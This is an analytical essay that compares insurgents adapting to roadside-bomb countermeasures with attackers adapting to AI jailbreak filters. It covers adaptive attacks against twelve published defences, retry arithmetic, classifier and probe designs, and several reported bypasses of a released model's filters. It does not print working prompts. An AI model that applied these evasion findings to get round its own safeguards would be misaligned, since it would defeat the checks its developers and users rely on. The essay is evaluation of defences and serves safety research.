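Anecdotes support the second reading. Trebbi and colleagues report that coalition forces fitted rollers to the front of vehicles to set off pressure-triggered bombs early, and that insurgents had found a way to counter the rollers by 2007. After troops received large numbers of metal detectors, the Taliban made bombs that were harder to detect, and in 2010 the coalition sent radar to find them. Canadian troops had an armoured vehicle, the Nyala, that seemed able to withstand Taliban mines until the Taliban used larger charges. In each case the equipment seems to have worked when it arrived. These stories could be unrepresentative, though,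 because people are more likely to record a dramatic countermove than a device that never worked or one that insurgents never beat.

The Afghan police offer a stronger test of whether the bombs improved, because they and the army units without coalition support mostly kept the same equipment and adopted few countermeasures. If the bombs had not improved, the share of explosions that caused casualties among these forces should have stayed steady. Instead, the chance that an explosion would kill or wound someone rose by about two percentage points a year for the police, or nearly 20 points over the whole period. The rise persisted when the researchers accounted for annual American purchases of equipment for the Afghan forces. The casualty rate also rose for civilians, who had no countermeasures.

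Bombs appear to have become more dangerous to people whose defences did not improve, while the danger to coalition troops changed little. This is roughly what we would expect if the coalition had to keep improving its defences just to stop the danger from rising. To estimate the effect of the coalition's investment, Trebbi and his co-authors assumed that without it the coalition's casualty rate would have risen as the police's did. In that case, 849 more attacks would have killed or wounded coalition troops. That is between 5% and 6% of the roughly 15,500 explosions that hit them, so the investment made a real difference, but a modest one for a programme of that size.

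The comparison has weaknesses. Police and coalition troops did different work, and the police took on more of the fighting as foreign forces withdrew. The study compared events within the same area, but each area was a square roughly 100 kilometres across, which could include both quiet towns and very dangerous roads. The evidence is thinner for the unsupported army units than for the police. The main analysis found a rise for those units, but the researchers saw no clear trend when they plotted the results by month. Insurgents may also have saved their best bombs for coalition convoys, in which case the police figures would understate how much the bombs had improved.

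Trebbi and his co-authors wanted to match each countermeasure's arrival in a district with what happened to the bombs there. They spent more than two years trying to get the necessary data declassified, but learned that it was too sensitive to release. In their 2018 draft, they acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove insurgents learned to defeat the new technology, and write that "we instead infer this indirectly". They also acknowledge that American investment may simply have been extraordinarily inefficient.

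The second reading is more likely for at least part of the spending. Bombs became deadlier to the police and to civilians but not to coalition troops, which would be odd if nothing the coalition bought had made any difference. But both readings can be true of different equipment, and the data cannot show how much of the money was spent on things that never worked.

An AI developer could settle the same question far more easily than an army, which cannot ethically leave a few units with old armour to see how many more of their soldiers die. The developer can keep a copy of last year's filter and test both it and the current filter against this year's jailbreaks. If the old filter does much worse, the updates have helped, even if the headline attack success rate has not changed.

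### The shrinking gap between fatal days

The rates describe how well each bomb worked. *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, *Science*, 2011) instead measures how quickly one deadly attack followed another. It analyzes a public list of coalition deaths province by province, and defines a fatal day as one on which insurgents killed at least one member of the coalition's forces.

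They found that the gaps between fatal days tended to shrink along a progress curve, a formula that engineers use to describe how factories speed up with practice:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

Here the first fatal day in a province counts as day zero. T(1) is the number of days from then until the next fatal day, T(n) is the gap just before the nth further fatal day, and b controls how fast the gaps shrink. If T(1) is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10 days. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if b is negative, they lengthen, which is what the defender wants.

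*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that Afghan provinces with a long fitted first gap tended to have a high b, so places that started quietly tended to escalate faster. The relationship between b and the logarithm of T(1) was close to a straight line. By the paper's formula, a first gap of 100 days implies a b of about 0.57. This suggested that planners could forecast the pace of the next several dozen fatal days in a province that had had only two. Brian Tivnan, one of the co-authors, told the University of Vermont's *when blue king fights red queen* that the method might not give the calendar date of the eleventh fatal event in Helmand, but would show the path from the second event to the fiftieth.

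To explain the curve, the researchers borrowed Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In their version, the insurgents are the Red Queen and the coalition is the Blue King. They treated each change in the Queen's lead as a coin toss that moves her one step ahead or one step back. After n tosses, her typical distance from the starting point is the square root of n. If a larger lead means proportionally more frequent fatal days, the gaps between fatal days shrink as n^(−0.5), so b is 0.5.

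Real provinces had values of b scattered widely around 0.5. In the model, b is 1 if the defender hardly responds, because the attacker's lead grows at every step, and near zero if the defender responds promptly to each move. The Blue King was also ahead in about half of the coin tosses' outcomes. The researchers thought this explained why about half of the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse.

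Roadside-bomb attacks escalated more slowly than attacks in general. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson and his co-authors concluded that the coalition was adapting better to IEDs than to other threats. They also found steady rates of fatal attacks in Kabul and Zabul provinces, which they saw as a sign of containment. These findings are some evidence that the spending on countermeasures had an effect, though JIEDDO, which did much of that spending, also helped fund the research. The formula does not show why one curve is flatter than another, so better countermeasures are only one possible reason.

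The curve also stopped fitting the data in Iraq, where the gaps shrank at first but began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge in 2007. The researchers fitted only the period before the turn and suggested restarting the count after such a break. That is sensible for describing a war in hindsight, but a commander using the forecast would not have known the break was coming.

### Objections to the progress curve

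One technical criticism was that the data record only whole days, so once fatal days come one after another, the gaps pile up at one day and could distort the fit. *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (Johnson, 2011) answered this fairly convincingly. Of the 16 regions in the Afghan analysis, 14 had no more than two one-day gaps. The exceptions were Helmand and Kandahar, and both stayed close to the line when Johnson cut their records short to remove the pile-up.

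The straight line could also come from errors in curve fitting, which his answer does not rule out. When someone fits a curve to noisy data, an error that makes the starting gap, T(1), too long usually makes the decline, b, too steep as well, because the curve still has to pass through the middle of the points. Such errors would create some link between T(1) and b even if the provinces had nothing in common. It is unclear how much of the observed relationship they explain.

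Others doubted the forecasts. *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, a blog post, complained that the *Science* paper fitted curves rather than making predictions, since it gave only one example of testing the formula on data that had been set aside. The earlier version had tested it a little more, with forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, each made without using that province to draw the straight line. These forecasts tracked the real dates reasonably well, but the test was still small, and the researchers chose the three provinces themselves.

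Political scientists objected to how little of the war the data covered. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a commentary on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the study used about 440 fatal IED attacks in Afghanistan, when troops had found or been hit by at least 21,000 IEDs. The study left out bombs that killed nobody, as well as attacks on civilians and Afghan forces. Johnson and his co-authors used only fatal days because other attacks happened almost daily, so the gaps between them could not shrink. The curve therefore follows only the 2% of bombs that got past every defence and killed a coalition soldier, and it could completely miss a change in the other 98%.

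The Monkey Cage also criticised the authors for dismissing rival explanations after little more than looking at charts of the war's main events. In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) offered a rival explanation with much more evidence behind it, from a study of 910 terrorist organisations active between 1968 and 2008. They too found that groups attacked faster as they carried out more attacks. On average, the gap between attacks was inversely proportional to the number of previous attacks, which corresponds to a b of about 1.

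They attributed this to the groups' growth. An attack attracts recruits, the recruits form new cells, and the cells plan their attacks in parallel. A group with ten cells attacks about ten times as often as a group with one, even if no cell has become quicker or more skilful. They found that larger groups attacked more often, but that experienced groups' attacks were no deadlier than beginners'. From this they concluded that size mattered more than learning.

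Johnson replied that his theory had never depended on learning. The Red Queen's lead could grow because of recruits, new technology, the other side's mistakes or a combination of these, and nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each province to show that numbers were the cause. He had been less cautious when he told Scientific American that the curve was the kind "associated with learning" and that practice makes perfect. The broader theory is easier to defend, but it makes the curve much less useful as evidence of adaptation, because if any cause can change the lead, shorter gaps between fatal attacks show only that the insurgents were killing more often.

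The Afghan bomb records show that from 2006 onwards a bomb was about as likely to explode as before, and an explosion was about as likely to hurt coalition troops. If fatal IED attacks on those troops became more frequent in the same years, the main reason must have been that insurgents were setting more bombs for them. That fits a growing insurgency better than a steady lead in technology, although bombmakers who had learned to work faster would produce the same result. Counts of successful jailbreaks are similarly ambiguous, since they can rise when more people are trying, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

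## Why tests with fixed attacks overstate a safeguard's strength

A controlled test is less ambiguous than a raw count of jailbreaks, because the testers know how many attacks they ran and can report the share that succeeded. But that share still depends on where the attacks came from. A fixed, or static, test uses a list of attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, watches how it responds and revises each attempt. If the Navy had tested its Acorn jammer only against trigger signals that bombers already used, the jammer would have scored very well, but the score would have stopped reflecting its performance once the bombers changed frequency.

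Fixed tests take few resources to run, and they let researchers compare defences on the same attacks. However, developers often build a defence using well-known attacks, so testing it on similar ones can overstate how well it would stop new ones. The attacks may also be out of date. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect.

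Leading models now resist most well-known jailbreaks. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that revised its request after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

Poor grading can distort either kind of test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same type of attack at 96.0% when they only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, and at 2.7% when an AI grader judged whether it was specific and convincing. Lax grading like this makes a defence look too weak. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that grading can also make a defence look too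 strong. If a defence contains a filter much like the grader, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything the grader misses.

### Twelve published defences

The best-known evidence on adaptive testing is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

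| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate classifier that checks text for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
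| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. MELON's result depended partly on secrecy. Attacks on this defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

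The classifiers failed largely because many of the successful inputs did not look harmful. A stricter classifier could have caught more of them, but only by flagging more harmless inputs too. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, already flagged many harmless inputs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it.

The underlying model also made a large difference. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, fixed attacks never succeeded, but an automated adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. With various defences added, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe more computing power would have raised these figures, but they did not test this.

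More than 500 red-teamers entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also given to the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because a large group had many chances at each scenario and the search had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Skilled people were therefore still ahead in 2025, but by much less than the gap between 100% and 69% suggests.

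The study has limits as evidence about deployed safeguards. Nasr and his co-authors wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so they used ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each one was to beat. Most of the twelve defences were research designs, and nobody was monitoring for suspicious accounts. The researchers also left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

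Later work supports the main finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on a small model rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code held, checking each answer before the user saw it and letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The result is impressive, but the task is narrow. A program can look for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise every dangerous answer about chemistry.

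### The earlier history of image classifiers

Much the same had happened earlier with programs that recognise images. By 2014, researchers knew that changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, could make such a program mislabel it. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers repeatedly published defences at leading conferences, and others broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, were among those who broke them.

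Training on a fixed set of weak attacks gave little protection against stronger ones. Generating new attacks throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kind of attack generated. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even defending against one kind of attack remained a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work.

Rando and his co-authors expect language models to be harder to defend than image classifiers. With images, researchers could limit how much each pixel changed, count any wrong label as a successful attack and have a program search for the worst case. With language, any text might be an attack, and people have to judge whether an answer is harmful. They also record a more hopeful view, that a safeguard only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to label everything correctly.

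### The arithmetic of retries

Even an accurate success rate for a single attempt can give false comfort, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1% and k at 1,000, the chance is 63%.

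| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A defence that cuts an attack's success rate tenfold means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. That may stop a person typing by hand, but not someone with a program that sends requests automatically.

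Nguyen and colleagues showed that repeating a harmful request can work without any jailbreak. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and their AI grader found no successes. They then sent each request 100 times in the same words. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the answers varied, and the grader counted at least one success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 answers gives the grader more chances to make a mistake.

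The formula also shows that a test with no successes is weak evidence of safety. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that professional red-teamers had attacked Claude Opus 5 ten times in each of 129 scenarios while it worked in a web browser with its strongest safeguards, and that every attempt had failed. If each attempt had a 0.23% chance of success, all 1,290 would still fail about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

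These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier to get past a safeguard than others. Suppose attacks on half of a model's forbidden requests succeed 20% of the time, and attacks on the other half never succeed. The average rate is 10%, so the formula predicts a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts at a request will succeed. The real figure is 45%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over many problems can fall far more slowly, because the hardest ones remain unsolved.

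Published tests also show that repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. With 200 independent attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker would be expected to succeed in about 27 scenarios, but succeeded in only 13.

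An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. Attackers can also copy one another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. When the organisers tried a selection of the contest's attacks on a range of models, success rates approached 100% within ten attempts for most of the models, including models that had not been in the contest. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, which may take thousands of attempts to find but very few to reuse.

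A later contest gives some idea of how these effects combine. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient. The paper treats the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

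Rate limits and bans restrict the number of attempts. At 50 requests a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days. A ban has a stronger effect because it can end the attempts altogether. If each failed attempt carries a probability q of losing the account, the chance of succeeding before a ban is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before a ban, however patient they are. Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. A banned attacker could open new accounts, but would need about eleven on average to succeed. These limits don't apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no account to ban.

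### The NIST argument that no set of safeguards is complete

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adaptive input. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, wrote the proof by adapting a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

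Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a safeguard as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He considers the statement "every program that outputs the text x is more than n bits long", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless words, so the statement must be true for some of them.

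Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof for one of the prompts, and outputs that prompt. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, the program stores only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

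Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked everything, which would be useless but would let no forbidden prompt through. To rule out a perfect filter, a proof would have to use the requirement that the filter let legitimate requests through, and Vassilev's proof does not use it.

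Vassilev also extends the theorem to real models, which accept only a limited length of text. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. He correctly points out that there are far too many for any organisation to check, but this is a limit on resources rather than on logic.

Even so, Vassilev's conclusion may well be right, because testers have found ways past almost every safeguard they have studied closely. If it is right, a developer can't test a safeguard once and declare it secure. Vassilev recommends continuously searching for new attacks, making regular updates, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

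The proof does not show that attacks are easy to find or that all safeguards are equally weak. It includes no method for finding a prompt that works and no estimate of how long the search would take. Vassilev's own aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The gap between the strongest and weakest models in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests suggests that developers can already make exploits much harder to find.

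Some of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also differed in this way, although all of them failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the automated search typically needed 13 attempts to find its first success. Spotlighting raised that only to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, and in 29% of cases the search never succeeded.

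## How long jailbreak filters have held

PIGuard was a research design that nobody was monitoring for attacks or repairing. AI companies run stronger filters around their own models, and testers usually measure the effort needed to beat them in hours rather than attempts. Anthropic has published the longest series of these measurements, starting with the filter it opened to the public in February 2025.

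### From written rules to a blocking threshold

Anthropic calls its filter Constitutional Classifiers, after the constitution that guides its training. The first version, published in January 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude wrote the training samples to fit the constitution's rules, so each sample came labeled as harmless or forbidden.

Anthropic trained the input and output classifiers on these samples. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it, so it can cut off an answer that starts harmlessly and turns dangerous. Both classifiers are language models. In a version Anthropic tested later, the input classifier was an adapted copy of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's small models.

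Each classifier produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which the filter blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent questions. To compare filters fairly in later tests, Anthropic gave them the same false-positive rate. It set each threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter resisted attack.

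### The prototype and the public test

The two main results from January 2025 come from different versions of the filter. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

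Anthropic tested a more practical version of its classifiers on 10,000 AI-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The Decoder reported that this version refused only 0.38% more harmless requests but needed 23.7% more computing power. Because the set of prompts was fixed, the test did not measure how well the classifiers stop attackers who adapt to them.

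The filter stopped more than 95% of prepared attacks, but it lasted less than a week in the public test in February, when attackers could adapt. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts. Four of them got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a true universal jailbreak.

### The redesign of January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new design that replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The old output classifier read answers without the requests, which attackers had exploited. The exchange classifier was harder to beat but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair, so the engineers looked for a first check that used less.

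They found it inside the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier called a linear probe turns them into a score:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

Here ψ(t) stands for the activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A high z means the probe classifies the text as likely to be harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe takes almost no extra compute to run.

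Training the probe was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would lead the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic therefore made the training depend mostly on the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful, so the opening counted for little. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

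In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The filter then bases its decision on both scores:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that either would miss alone.

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack four versions of its jailbreak filter. It counted a bypass as serious if the model answered at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a full bypass means the model answered all eight.

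| Version | Attack queries | Serious bypasses | Full bypasses | Share of live traffic refused | Computing power (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid programme | 0.036% | 28 |
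| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing power are large and easy to verify. The gain in strength is less certain, because the final version faced the fewest attacks. At the old pair's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four serious bypasses on average. If the queries were independent, a filter no better than the old pair would still have had at most one serious bypass about 12% of the time. It would have had no full bypass about a third of the time.

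The paper's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version also holds only under a stricter definition than the paper's own. That definition requires a jailbreak to work on a majority of the target questions, and a red-teamer took 30 hours to find the one serious bypass, which answered at least six of the eight. The paper's stronger claim, that no attack answered all eight in detail, still holds. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort, after everyone inside the programme had failed.

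A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science test under two attacks, both of kinds that had beaten the old pair of filters. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. Random guessing would earn 25%. Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that do less damage, and the gap between the two scores suggests it is right.

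### Ten minutes, seven hours and the 2026 tests

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that two models released six months apart took 10 minutes and more than 7 hours to jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the second model took roughly 40 times as much effort to break.

However, the two times measure different kinds of work. The testers beat the first model with a public weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent discovering it. For the second model, they had to invent a method. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the second developer had blocked the published attacks. This is a considerable achievement because it stops anyone who can only copy those attacks, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop an attack like the testers' new one.

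UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a skilled attacker can evidently avoid most of the damage to answers that Anthropic measured. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In 2026, the institute's testers also found universal jailbreaks that got cyberattack requests past OpenAI's filters in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable.

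These times probably understate how long an outsider would need. The testers could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decided what to block, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This is like giving a bomber the jammer's list of frequencies. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones. In the same month, FAR.AI's testers failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI was testing the repaired product.

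OpenAI had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Under the best jailbreak found, the model solved 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with the original safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks, but that result applies only to this one jailbreak.

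Filters may be weaker against cyberattack requests than against biological ones. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Defenders also need to find flaws in software, so permitted help is harder to separate from forbidden help in cybersecurity.

### Claude Fable 5 and its reported bypasses

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations that defend important software. Both used the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 had the full set of filters for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

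Outside testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, who could adapt their attacks, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In a fixed test, one partner combined harmful requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

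UK AISI's partial bypass of Fable 5 is the best documented, because both the institute and the developer, Anthropic, acknowledged it. On launch day, the institute's Xander Davies wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic also mentioned the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak in its announcement.

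Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed that he had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic replied that he had worn down the model's refusals without defeating the separate classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Screenshots of dangerous-looking answers cannot show that a filter failed, and only Anthropic could check its logs. The company had a strong incentive to play down the claim, but its explanation is plausible, because a filter that quietly hands difficult requests to another model makes it easy to credit an answer to the wrong model.

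Amazon's researchers reported the most important bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the filter almost certainly let through something it was supposed to stop.

The dispute is about how dangerous the results were. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of the more powerful Mythos model. Anthropic disagreed. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the work was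 exactly what defenders need AI to do (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic chose both the comparison models and the expert, but anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. No comparable public evidence supports the claim that Amazon had unlocked Mythos's full abilities.

Anthropic says it deliberately made the filter block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers got only requests in this margin past the filter, not dangerous ones. The margin made Fable 5 less useful to many honest users. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic changed the biology filter in August so that it sent about 85% fewer requests to the older model.

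The filter failed within two days of launch if its purpose was to block every request that its designers had marked for blocking. But by the end of June, nobody had publicly shown that it had failed to withhold abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere.

After the episode, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score 0. The scale addresses part of Willison's old complaint, since partial jailbreaks can now be rated as serious. But a jailbreak's score can fall because other companies have released more capable models, even if the filter is as easy to beat as before.

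### Whether the jailbreak caused the export order

Late on Friday, 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

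The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Any account of why the government issued the order therefore relies on what each side told the public and the press.

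According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. Axios reported that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source close to the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

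Later evidence supports the Wall Street Journal's report that Amazon's findings had alarmed the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE at first suggested that the UK tests had prompted the order, though the same article carried the Journal's report. In its 30 June account, Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against that particular bypass. Davies had announced the UK result on launch day, but no order followed until Amazon called.

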